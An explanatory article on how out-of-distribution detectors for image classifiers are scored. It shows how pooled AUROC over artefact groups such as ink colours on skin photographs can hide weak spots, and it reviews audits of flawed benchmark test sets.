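# Testing out-of-distribution detectors across artefact types and colours: how the choice of test images can hide their weaknesses

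## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is a safeguard for image classifiers and other machine-learning systems. A classifier learns its task from labelled examples, and its answers cannot be relied on for inputs that look unlike those examples. A detector runs alongside the classifier, gives each input a score, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. For example, a classifier that labels skin lesions as malignant or benign might be trained only on photographs without pen marks or measuring tools. If a clinic then submits a photograph with purple pen marks on the skin, the classifier will still give one of its two labels, perhaps with high confidence. If the detector's score for that photograph passes the threshold, the software withholds the diagnosis and hands the case to a person. Otherwise, the diagnosis goes to the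 doctor.

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, set up this case with real photographs from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). They trained classifiers on 25,266 images free of ink, rulers and colour charts, and held back 6,316 equally clean images for testing. Another 2,358 images had ink on them. Accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on images with purple ink than on clean ones, and about 9 points lower on images with black ink. The inked and clean images show different lesions, which may account for part of the gap, but the classifiers' answers on inked images deserve less trust either way. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, describe the danger as silent failure, in which the model makes an error and its output contains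 no sign of it.

### What counts as out of distribution

An image is in-distribution (ID) when it is like the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the training data in a way that the designer of the test has specified. This definition relies on the designer's judgement because a sharper line is hard to draw. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a public benchmark for detectors, formally defines a source of images as OOD if practically all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has practically none. Photographs of cars meet this condition for a classifier of animals. Read literally, the definition also makes inked lesions OOD if the training distribution contains no ink. Yet Zhang and colleagues treat an image as ID as long as its class has not changed, since a blurry dog is still a dog. Anthony and colleagues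 instead declare which images count as OOD, because they argue that an absolute boundary would presuppose a perfect detector.

The ink is an artefact, a visible feature that is not part of what the classifier should assess. Other examples are rulers and colour charts beside a lesion, or a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. The lesion is the region of interest (ROI), the part of the image that contains the evidence for the classifier's task. For a classifier that detects enlarged hearts in X-rays, the ROI is the heart.

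Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the classes stay the same. If $x$ is the image and $y$ is its label, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. For example, a benign mole with ink on it is still a benign mole. Under semantic shift, classes appear that were absent from training. The same artefact can cause either kind of shift, depending on the task. Anthony and colleagues also tested classifiers that sort metal nuts into four classes (no defect, bent, flipped, scratched). An ink stain on a nut is a new kind of defect, so it counts as semantic shift, whereas ink on skin counts as covariate shift. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject covariate-shifted images at all, and the answer affects how to design a test.

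Ink is one of many things that can change between training and use. Hong and colleagues list seven factors for medical images: the imaging technique, the area of the body, the angle of view, image quality, the acquisition protocol, the class of target, and the group of patients. A hospital can often identify a change of scanner or site from an image's records. Anthony and colleagues point out that ink is not recorded there, so the detector has to find it in the pixels.

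Researchers also grade OOD inputs by difficulty, calling those that are hard to detect near-OOD and those that are easy far-OOD. These names reflect the assumption that inputs closer to the training data are harder to detect. Some early results fit this assumption. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text and found that their detector distinguished tweets from newspaper text much better than it distinguished weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, measured the statistical distance between whole image datasets and found that detection tended to worsen as the distance shrank. For example, patches cropped from larger pictures were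 farther from the training set than the same pictures shrunk to size, and the patches were easier to detect.

The assumption that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect can also be built into the definition of "near". ImageNet, a large photograph collection, has a thousand varied classes, so it is hard to say what is semantically near to them. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the OOD sets for ImageNet into near and far by how well detectors did on them, which makes near-OOD harder by definition, whether or not it looks more like ImageNet. The assumption is also about how similar a whole input is to the training data as a whole, which is separate from how closely a pen mark resembles the lesion. For that kind of resemblance, Anthony and colleagues report an opposite tendency, which they call the Invisible Gorilla Effect. Detectors tend to find hard artefacts more easily when the artefacts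 look like the ROI.

### Three ways to compute a score

The simplest detectors use the classifier's own confidence. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the maximum softmax probability and treating a low value as a warning. Suppose a clean photograph yields logits of 2.0 for benign and 0.5 for malignant. The exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, so the maximum probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. An inked photograph yields logits of 1.1 and 0.7, which give 3.00 / (3.00 + 2.01), or 0.60. With a threshold of 0.70, the software reports the diagnosis for the clean photograph and withholds it for the inked one.

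These probabilities are poor measures of how likely the classifier is to be right. Because the exponential grows so fast, a modest change in the logits can change the probabilities a lot. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. Their detector still separated noise from digits fairly well, because it only needs real digits to get higher confidence than noise, and they tended to. The detector fails when an artefact raises one of the logits. If the ink had raised the benign logit to 3.7 and left the malignant one at 0.7, the maximum probability would have been 0.95, and the detector would have rated the photograph as more normal than the clean one.

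Maximum softmax probability is a confidence-based score, a label that Anthony and colleagues give to any detector that works from the classifier's output or from its penultimate layer, the one just before it. Feature-based detectors work from hidden layers, where the network represents each image as a long list of numbers, its features. The best known is the Mahalanobis score of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They run the training images through the network, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ for each class $c$, and compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how much the features vary around those means and how they vary together. The score of a new image $x$ with features $f(x)$ is its distance to the nearest class mean:

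$$D(x) = \min_c \; (f(x) - \mu_c)^{\top} \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

(Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front, so that high values mean normal. Strictly speaking the quantity is a squared distance.)

The inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to shifts in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated features with training variances of 9 and 0.25, and the benign mean is at (5, 2) and the malignant mean at (14, 4). A photograph at (8, 2) is 3 units from the benign mean along the first feature, so its score is 3² / 9 = 1. A photograph at (5, 3) is only 1 unit away along the second feature, but its score is higher, 1² / 0.25 = 4, because clean photographs hardly vary along that feature. (The distances to the malignant mean are 20 and 13, so benign is the nearest class for both.) When features are correlated, the same division by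 variance applies along the combined directions in which the training data vary independently.

Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than maximum softmax probability did, and better than plain Euclidean distance, which treats every direction alike. The result also depended on the layer, and for several test sets early layers gave better separation than the final features. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) describes the penultimate layer as a frequent choice for computing the score, so the distinction from confidence-based detectors is not entirely clear.

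Reconstruction-based detectors do not use the classifier. Each has its own model, which learns to rebuild clean training images, and the score is the error between an input and its rebuilt copy. Anthony and colleagues include one based on a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures, and they score it by mean squared error. For example, suppose four neighbouring pixels have brightnesses of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model returns 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.70, the error is 0.05² / 4, or about 0.0006. If a pen mark darkens the third pixel to 0.10, a model that has only rebuilt clean skin may still fill in 0.60, and the error rises a hundredfold to 0.50² / 4, or about 0.06. The method relies on the model reproducing ink poorly, because if the model copies the mark accurately, the error stays small and the detector does not flag the photograph.

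Anthony and colleagues compared 40 detectors, of which 13 are confidence-based, 17 are feature-based and five are separate from the classifier. The remaining five change how the classifier learns, for instance by training it to give low-confidence predictions on unrelated pictures.

### From scores to a grade

Researchers evaluate a detector by running it on images they already know to be in-distribution or out-of-distribution. A small example has five clean photographs and five with ink marks, and a higher score means the detector rates the image as more anomalous.

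| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | clean | clean | clean | inked | clean | inked | inked | inked | clean | inked |

The main figure usually reported is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct alarms against the share of false ones as the threshold moves. The area is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a random ID input. The table's five inked and five clean photographs can be paired in 25 ways, one inked with one clean. The inked photograph at 4 scores higher than three clean ones, those at 6, 7 and 8 each score higher than four, and the one at 10 scores higher than all five. The inked photograph therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 80%. A score unrelated to the ink would rank the inked photograph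 higher in half the pairs on average, so 50% is chance, and 100% means perfect separation.

AUROC covers all thresholds, but a clinic has to pick one. The other common measure therefore uses a single threshold. Researchers treat one of the groups as positive and set the threshold so that the detector correctly recognises a given share of the positives, usually 95%. This share is the true-positive rate. They then report the share of the other group that the detector wrongly labels positive, which is called the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR@95).

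The false-positive rate depends on which group counts as positive. Papers differ on this, so anyone comparing figures from two papers has to check it first. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive. With five inked photographs, a true-positive rate of at least 95% means catching all five, so the threshold must drop to 4. Two clean photographs, at 5 and 9, then raise false alarms, and the false-positive rate is 40%. Liang and colleagues count ID inputs as positive, as do Lee and colleagues, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) does the same. Under this convention, the detector must accept all five clean photographs, up to the one at 9, so it also accepts the inked ones at 4, 6, 7 and 8, and the false-positive rate is 80%. The detector and photographs are the same in both cases, but the 40% is the share of clean photographs whose patients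 lose their diagnosis, while the 80% is the share of inked photographs that get one anyway.

AUROC avoids this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, swapping the two groups and reversing the scores does not change its value. It also does not depend on the proportions of the two groups. The area under the precision-recall curve, which many papers also report, depends both on which group is treated as positive and on the proportions. Anthony and colleagues give insensitivity to proportions as a reason for their choice of measures, because some ink colours in their data are far more common than others. Estimates from a small group are still less reliable.

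A fixed-threshold figure can also depend on very few images. If the clean photograph that scored 9 had scored 5.5, the AUROC would have risen from 80% to 92%, and the false-positive rate with ID as positive would have dropped from 80% to 20%. Anthony and colleagues report a false-positive rate, but at a true-positive rate of 80%, so their figures can't be compared with the more common ones at 95%.

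### How a benchmark is built

Researchers usually build a test from existing datasets. They train a classifier on one dataset, which serves as ID, and use several others as OOD. In the smallest benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, the ID set is CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The near-OOD group consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects, but of other kinds. The far-OOD group consists of four datasets, which show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. Zhang and colleagues first removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scenery set because their content overlapped with CIFAR. The detector then scores 9,000 ID test images and all the OOD images, and each OOD set gives one AUROC.

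The main results table gives the average for each group of datasets. Maximum softmax probability, for example, gets 88.03% across the two near-OOD datasets and 90.73% across the four far-OOD datasets. Its score on house numbers alone is only in a separate online table.

A benchmark for artefacts uses the same design, with clean images as the ID set and images that carry the artefact as the OOD sets. The designer has many choices to make, starting with the type of artefact. Anthony and colleagues used ink and colour charts on skin, ink on metal nuts and pills, and artificial squares on chest X-rays. Choosing an artefact also means choosing a source dataset, which has its own cameras, marking habits and mix of colours. A designer who puts all inked photographs into one set is choosing a colour mix, even if unintentionally, because the set keeps whatever proportions the clinics produced.

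An artefact's size and position matter too. Anthony and colleagues left out colour charts that covered 10% of the image or more, since detectors found these easily in every colour. Their squares on the X-rays covered 1% of the image and sat at random positions. Larger squares, or squares always placed in a corner, would test the same detector differently. The way borrowed images are prepared also affects the score. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, Liang and colleagues' detector scored an AUROC of 97.1% on patches cropped from Tiny ImageNet and 90.7% on images from the same dataset shrunk to size.

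Results also depend on how the detector's settings are chosen. The detector introduced by Liang and colleagues has two settings. They tried 10 values for one and 21 for the other, and picked the best combination using 1,000 images from the dataset they then tested on. Zhang and colleagues object that this leaks information about the test and makes the results look too good, so they tune on separate images from classes that do not occur in the test. For the Mahalanobis score, the main setting is the layer, and one of the networks in the study by Anthony and colleagues has 66 to choose from. They report the best layer for each type of artefact separately. This is a fair way to assess what a detector could achieve, but a hospital could not do the same without knowing beforehand which artefact would appear.

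## Theory: how one average score can conceal a weak spot

When an OOD set contains several kinds of artefact, the overall AUROC is an average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by its number of images. A detector can therefore do badly on one kind and still get a good overall score, as long as the set contains enough images with easier artefacts.

### The pooled score as a weighted average

Suppose the ID test set has $M$ images and the OOD set has $N$ images in $K$ groups, for example one group per ink colour. Group $G_k$ has $n_k$ images. The detector gives every image a score $s$, which is higher for more anomalous images. The pooled AUROC $A$ is the share of all $N \times M$ pairs in which the OOD image scores higher than the ID image (a tie counts as half):

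$$A = \frac{1}{NM} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \; \sum_{x \in G_k} \; \sum_{z \in \mathrm{ID}} \mathbf{1}[s(x) > s(z)]$$

For a single group, the two inner sums count the pairs in which an image from that group outscores an ID image. The group takes part in $n_k M$ pairs, so the count is $n_k M A_k$, where $A_k$ is the group's own AUROC against the same ID images. Substituting this and cancelling $M$ gives

$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N} \, A_k$$

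The small example with five clean and five inked photographs follows this rule. Suppose the inked photographs that scored 4 and 6 have black ink, and those that scored 7, 8 and 10 have purple ink. The black ones outscore clean photographs in 7 of 10 pairs (70%) and the purple ones in 13 of 15 (87%). With weights of 2/5 and 3/5, the average is 28% + 52% = 80%, the AUROC for all five inked photographs.

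The formula also shows how poorly a detector can perform on one group while the pooled score stays high. If a group has weight $w$ and score $A_k$, and all the others score 100%, the pooled score is $(1 - w) + w A_k$. The pooled score can therefore be 95% even when detection is at chance level in a group that makes up a tenth of the images, or when the AUROC is zero in a group that makes up a twentieth.

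The share of OOD images that a detector misses follows the same rule if the threshold is set using only ID data. For example, if a hospital sets the threshold so that 80% of clean images pass, adding or removing inked images does not change the threshold. The detector then catches or misses each OOD image regardless of which others are in the set, so the pooled share of misses is the average of the group shares, weighted by $n_k / N$. The rule fails when the threshold depends on the OOD images. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, set theirs to catch 95% of the OOD images. A detector can meet that target while missing every image in a group that makes up less than 5% of the set.

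Another condition is that every group has to be compared with the same ID images. Suppose a designer instead collects one clean and one inked photograph from each of two clinics, and the camera at the first clinic raises all scores. The first clinic's clean photograph scores 5 and its inked one 6, while the second clinic's score 1 and 2. The AUROC within each clinic is 100%. In the pooled set, the second clinic's inked photograph scores below the first clinic's clean one, so only three of the four pairs of inked and clean photographs are in the right order, and the AUROC falls to 75%. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove the general formula for the pooled AUROC, a weighted sum over every pairing of a positive group with a negative group. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) had already given it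 for two groups, building on work by Kallus and Zhou from 2019.

If all groups share one ID set, a detector that beats another on every group also beats it on every mix, because both averages have the same weights. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, show that this is no longer guaranteed when each group has its own positives and negatives. They compared scores for predicting a classifier's mistakes on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. In 14 of 18 comparisons, one score did better than the other on every kind of corruption. On fresh images, they could certify that 10 of these 14 better scores stay ahead under any mix. For one of the other four, they found a mix that put it at least 5 points behind.

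### Ink, charts and an unchanged detector

Anthony and colleagues report results for the Mahalanobis score on skin photographs that show how large the effect of pooling can be. The AUROC is 77.0% for red ink, the only ink colour they class as similar to the lesions, and 63.6% for purple, black and green ink together. Their counts by colour come to 22 red images and 2,342 others, or 2,364 in all (six more than the total they give in the text). The pooled score is

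$$\frac{22 \times 77.0 + 2342 \times 63.6}{2364} = 63.7\%$$

Weighting the two groups equally would give 70.3%, and testing with red ink only would give 77.0%. Because red images make up less than 1% of the set, even an AUROC of zero on them would lower the pooled score only to 63.0%. Here the weak group is the large one, so the pooled score is close to the detector's performance on most inked photographs.

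The pooled score rises when the designer adds colour charts. The same archive has 2,133 photographs with small charts of a single colour, and the AUROC on these is about 96%. The new pooled score is (2,364 × 63.7 + 2,133 × 96.0) / 4,497, or about 79%. This is 15 points higher, although the detector's performance on ink has not changed.

The share of missed images changes even more. When the threshold lets 80% of clean images pass, the Mahalanobis score misses 54% of photographs with red ink, 64% of those with other ink and about 1% of those with small charts. In a test with ink only, it misses about 1,500 of 2,364 photographs, or 64%. With the charts included, it misses about 1,520 of 4,497, or 34%, and nearly all of the missed photographs contain ink. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that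 researchers evaluate detectors with little regard for the threshold. Reporting the missed share alongside AUROC partly answers this objection, but pooling the artefacts can still hide the weakness on ink.

The mix of test images can also change which of two detectors looks better. Maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 69.8% on red ink, 7 points behind the Mahalanobis score, and 68.7% on other ink, 5 points ahead of it. A designer who tests only red ink would therefore choose the Mahalanobis score. Pooling all the ink puts maximum softmax probability ahead, and this would reverse only if red images made up more than about 40% of the set. Adding the small charts, on which maximum softmax probability gets only about 56%, puts the Mahalanobis score ahead again, by 79% to 63%.

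These sums illustrate the formula and do not reproduce an actual test. The formula requires one fixed detector, but Anthony and colleagues chose the best settings for each type of artefact. A Mahalanobis detector that used the same layer throughout could at best match the published figure for every group, so 63.7% and 79% are upper limits. Maximum softmax probability has no settings to choose, so the comparison somewhat favours the Mahalanobis score.

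### How artefact size changes the average

Including larger artefacts instead of adding a new kind can produce a similar rise in the pooled score. Anthony and colleagues labelled 5,967 photographs that contained charts of a single colour. They kept the 2,133 whose charts covered no more than 10% of the image area and dropped the other 3,834, whose larger charts are easy to detect in any colour.

They give no exact AUROC for the large charts, but the pooled score hardly depends on it. Adding the large charts to the inked photographs and small charts would raise the pooled score from 79% to 88% if their AUROC were 99%, and to 89% if it were 100%. Inked photographs would fall from 53% of the test set to 28%.

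Large charts would also make the results for the two colour groups look more alike. On small charts, the Mahalanobis score gets 96.7% for colours similar to the lesions and 95.4% for the others, a gap of 1.3 points. Adding large charts, again at 99%, would raise the figures to about 98.2% and 97.7% and shrink the gap to 0.4 points. A researcher could easily conclude that colour makes no difference to this detector, when most of the images were too easy for colour to matter.

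Leaving out the large charts was therefore reasonable for a study of colour. It would be the wrong choice for a hospital that wants to know how many of its own photographs a detector will catch, if most of the charts in those photographs are large. Removing these charts also changed the mix of colours, because it left only 5 of the 42 photographs with black charts but 904 of the 2,334 with blue ones.

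### Equal weights, worst groups and full tables

The table below shows three summaries of the published values for the Mahalanobis score. The groups are red ink, other ink, charts in similar colours and charts in dissimilar colours. The last row uses an assumed AUROC of 99% for large charts.

| Test set | Images | Pooled AUROC | Equal-weight average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ink only | 22 | 77.0% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
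| All ink | 2,364 | 63.7% | 70.3% | 63.6% |
| All ink and small charts | 4,497 | 79.0% | 83.2% | 63.6% |
| All ink and all single-colour charts | 8,331 | 88.2% | 84.1% | 63.6% |

An equal-weight average stops a large group from dominating a small one. Movahhedrad and colleagues point out that it differs from the pooled AUROC, so researchers have to state which of the two they report. The equal-weight average isn't necessarily stricter. With ink and small charts, it is 4 points higher than the pooled score, mainly because the 22 photographs with red ink now carry a quarter of the weight instead of less than 1%. The result also depends on how the designer divides the images. If each of the seven chart colours were its own group, with an AUROC of about 96%, the average would be 90%.

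Anthony and colleagues weight the artefacts equally in the column that summarises how much each detector's AUROC drops on dissimilar colours. For the Mahalanobis score, the drop is 13.3 points on ink and 1.3 points on charts. The column lists the average, 7.3 points, although neither artefact produced a drop of that size.

Reporting the worst group solves the problem of dilution, since the worst-group figure in the table stays at 63.6% however many charts the designer adds. Its main drawback is noise in small groups. A group's AUROC is the mean, over its images, of the share of ID images that each one outscores, so it is imprecise when there are few images. If the scores of clean and red-inked photographs followed bell curves of equal width, the standard error for the 22 red images would be about 5 points, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 67% to 87%. For the 2,342 other inked images,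 the standard error would be about 0.6 points. The confidence intervals that Anthony and colleagues report do not include this error. They cover the variation among 25 trained classifiers, and training more classifiers does not increase the number of red-inked photographs.

Reporting the lowest of several noisy scores also makes a detector look worse than it is. Suppose a detector's true AUROC is 70% for every colour and each colour has 22 images. The lowest of four measured AUROCs would be about 64% on average, and the lowest of twenty about 60%. In the most extreme version, each image is its own group. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) rejects this version because a single OOD image that the classifier labels with high confidence would bring the score close to zero.

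Groups that are too coarse cause the opposite error. Purple, black and green ink together score 63.6%, but black ink alone is harder to detect. Anthony and colleagues report that the AUROC for red ink is 31.5% higher than for black. If that is a ratio, black ink scores about 58.5%, so the average for the worst group in the table conceals a weaker group within it.

One way to deal with the noise is to set a minimum group size. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) reports an AUROC for each group of patients, and includes a group in its pooled estimate only if it has at least thirty positive–negative pairs. This rule would not work for artefacts, because every OOD image forms a pair with every ID image. The five photographs with small black charts form 31,580 pairs with the 6,316 clean test images, yet one unusual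 photograph could move the group's AUROC by up to 20 points. A minimum for artefacts has to count OOD images instead of pairs, and should be set through sample-size planning.

*In or Out?* (2023), a study of OOD tests for ImageNet classifiers, proposes counting failures instead of averaging. It adds 17 sets of 400 simple synthetic images and keeps them out of the summary scores. A detector fails a set if its false-positive rate exceeds a chosen limit, and the study suggests 10%. Some detectors mostly passed on single-colour images but failed completely on black ones, which an average over colours could have hidden. Based on the missed shares above, the Mahalanobis score would fail a 10% limit on both ink groups and pass on both chart groups. However, this method treats a detector that misses 11% of a group the same as one that misses all of it.

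A full table of group scores and image counts keeps the most information. Readers can use it to compute the pooled score, the equal-weight average and the worst group score, or to weight the groups by the proportions they expect in their own clinic. But someone has to label every artefact by hand, and the table can be long. With four ink colours and seven chart colours, a table for 40 detectors has 440 entries, many of them based on few images, and readers still have to work out which detector to buy. For most purposes, a pooled score with the table behind it is more useful than either alone.

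### Artefacts that are not in the test

None of these summaries can show a weakness on an artefact that is missing from the test set. Such an artefact has $n_k = 0$, so it has no weight in the pooled score. The equal-weight average and the worst-group score cover only the groups present, and the full table has no row for the missing artefact. This is why the first row of the table above gives 77.0% three times. A designer whose only inked photographs had red ink would see no sign of the weakness on purple and black ink.

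The gap is hard to avoid because people choose the test images. According to *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022), the accepted procedure is to test on datasets that people already consider OOD. Some researchers also search for the worst case within a small range of pixel changes around each test image, but according to the same paper, this range is too small to cover the space of possible outliers. For example, turning a purple pen mark green changes the pixels far more than such a search allows.

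A hospital can at least calculate how much an artefact missing from the test could affect the AUROC. If the artefact will appear in a fraction $a$ of the OOD images in use, and the measured pooled AUROC is $A$, the AUROC in use will lie between $(1 - a)A$ and $(1 - a)A + a$. If the measured AUROC is 79% and the untested artefact appears in a fifth of the OOD images, the range is 63% to 83%. Testing more images of the artefacts already covered would not narrow this range.

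## Audits of existing test sets

An AUROC measures a detector's reliability only if the images labelled OOD are OOD. Researchers who take OOD images from an existing dataset often use class names to decide what is new to the classifier. Several studies have since checked these choices. Some of the flaws they found make detectors look worse than they are, such as OOD images that contain familiar objects. Others make detectors look better, such as choosing a detector's settings on the test images.

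### Familiar objects in OOD images

In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked random samples of 400 images from the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet classifiers. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed no object from any of the thousand ImageNet classes, even in the background. In Places, a set of scenery photographs, 59.5% of the sampled images failed this test, as did 57.0% in Species, a set of photographs of living things. These percentages exclude unclear images and, given the sample size, are accurate to about 5 percentage points. The failure rates were much lower for OpenImage-O (4.9%) and for a set of plant photographs from the website iNaturalist (2.5%).

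Some of the overlap comes from similar classes. Places has a class called "hayfield" and ImageNet has one called "hay". The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which fit the ImageNet class "mushroom". Other images have an unrelated label but show an ImageNet object. A texture image labelled "striped" may show a zebra, and a picture of the sky may include a plane.

Classifiers that recognise more objects score worse on these images. One photograph labelled OOD shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer, the stronger of the two networks compared, recognised the pole with high confidence, so its correct answer counts as a detection error. The weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing and had low confidence, which counts as a success.

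The formula for pooled scores shows roughly how large this effect can be. Suppose a detector separates the truly OOD images in Species perfectly but treats the familiar 57% like ID images, for an AUROC of 50% on them. Its measured AUROC is then 0.43 × 100% + 0.57 × 50%, or about 72%. A second detector gets only 80% on the truly OOD images, but its classifier fails to detect the familiar objects, so it gets 85% on the images that contain them. Its measured AUROC is about 83%, so it appears to be the better detector.

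Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein also measured the effect by removing the familiar images and testing a vision transformer again, with the threshold set so that 95% of ID images passed. On Species, the share of OOD images missed fell by 25.6 percentage points for maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score, so the familiar images had also made the difference between the two detectors look smaller. In the original set, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector was counted as missing contained ID objects.

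They then built a cleaner set called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image and dropped any that showed, or might have shown, an ID object. To help them remember the thousand ID classes, they displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions beside each image. This may have introduced a slight bias, since people more easily notice an object that is listed among the predictions.

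Because NINCO is divided into classes, it also shows where a detector fails. The best combination of network and detector missed 27.5% of images on average across the 64 classes, but it missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often labelled as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it labelled as bagels. A network trained on a larger set of classes identified 92% of the fur seals correctly, so the photographs contain enough information to tell the animals apart.

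### A trained class with an OOD label

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traces an unusually low score to a different mistake. The test used a collection of documents such as memos, forms and résumés, and labelled memos OOD even though the classifier had trained on them and the detector had used them to learn what ID documents look like. Memos had seemed a good near-OOD class because they resemble the other documents. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, which means that when a memo was paired with a document labelled ID, the detector rated the memo as more normal about two times out of three.

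This detector computes a Mahalanobis score from how a network's features change when some of its components are switched off. Two simpler detectors that use the features directly also did poorly. The ordinary Mahalanobis score got 55.5%, and distance to the nearest training examples got 63.4%. Balachandran then deleted the memos, retrained the classifier and refitted the detectors. The first detector's score rose from 32.6% to 91.1%, and the two simpler detectors got 93.7% and 92.4%.

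A leaked class can score above 50%, so a leak can be mistaken for an ordinary weak result. Suppose a detector has learned from ten equally large classes, and a tester labels each one OOD in turn and compares it with the other nine. Each pair of classes is compared twice, once in each direction, and the two results add up to 100%, so the ten AUROCs must average 50%. Unusual classes score higher than those near the centre of the training data. When Balachandran leaked classes of CIFAR-10 on purpose, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score with one network ranged from 25% for one class to 73% for cats.

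Balachandran proposes a test for such leaks that does not require retraining the network. A linear classifier learns from labels to separate the suspect class from the rest, and the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors do the same task without labels. The test reports a leak if the classifier reaches an AUROC of at least 95% and both detectors stay below 65%. A network trained on memos has learned to distinguish them from other documents, so the classifier does well, but the detectors treat memos as normal and do badly.

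In a trial on four image classifiers, the test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks, missing two that involved cats, and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Directly comparing results with and without the suspect class in the detector's fitting data was more reliable. The better detector's AUROC was between 25% and 78% with the class included, and between 81% and 100% after Balachandran removed it and left the network unchanged.

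The evidence for the test is still limited. The 52 cases share four networks, so they are far from independent. On the kind of features used in the trial, the test flags the memos, whose leak led to its development, in only two of five training runs. On the original detector's features the memo leak is obvious, but the test raised false alarms on three of five classes that had been removed from the fitting data.

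Balachandran also ran the test on 24 standard pairings of a classifier with an OOD set. The test flagged a leak in one, a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10. Balachandran considers this a false alarm, because the narrow classes of CIFAR-100 cover much of what CIFAR-10 shows. The result is reassuring about false alarms but gives little evidence of how common leaks are, because each OOD set came from a different dataset than the training images, so no trained class could have ended up in it by this route. The only accidental leak the study reports is in the document collection.

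A set can pass this test and still have other flaws. Two of the 24 pairings used STL-10 as the OOD set for a CIFAR-10 classifier, although the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. By the definition in *In or Out?*, most of STL-10 is in-distribution for such a classifier. The test did not flag these pairings, because the detectors could tell the two datasets apart reasonably well, with AUROCs of up to 77% and 80% on the two networks.

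### Differences the classifier never learned

An OOD image can be free of familiar objects and still differ from the training data in a way that the classifier has learned to ignore. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, study which differences a classifier can register. In the simplest case, each class $i$ forms a round cloud of points around a mean $\mu_i$, and the classifier is linear. They define the semantic difference space as all the directions that can be built from differences between class means:

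$$S = \mathrm{span}(\{\mu_1 - \mu_2, \dots, \mu_{k-1} - \mu_k\})$$

They prove that a trained linear classifier ignores every change outside this space. For example, they trained one on four classes with means at (2, 2, 2, 2), (2, −2, 2, 2), (−2, 2, 2, 2) and (−2, −2, 2, 2), which differ only in the first two numbers. An OOD group around (2, 2, −2, −2) is far from all four means, but its first two numbers match the first class, and three detectors did no better than chance on it. The same detectors scored between 74% and 80% on a group around (0, 2, −2, −2), whose first number also differs from all four classes.

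If ink made no difference to whether a lesion was malignant, it would fall outside this space, and a detector that used only the output of such a classifier could not find it. Real networks may not fit this result exactly, because the proof for non-linear classifiers relies on simplifying assumptions, such as independence between inputs. Hidden layers may also keep information that the output no longer uses, and feature-based detectors can pick it up.

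The theory did predict the results of an experiment with dog breeds. Long and colleagues trained one classifier with 100 breeds merged into a single class, alongside 99 non-dog classes. When they tested 15 detectors on breeds left out of training, all of them scored between 50% and 53%. When they trained another classifier with the 100 breeds as separate classes, the detectors scored between 59% and 77%. A benchmark that labelled new breeds OOD for the first classifier would make every detector look useless, even though that classifier was not trained to tell breeds apart.

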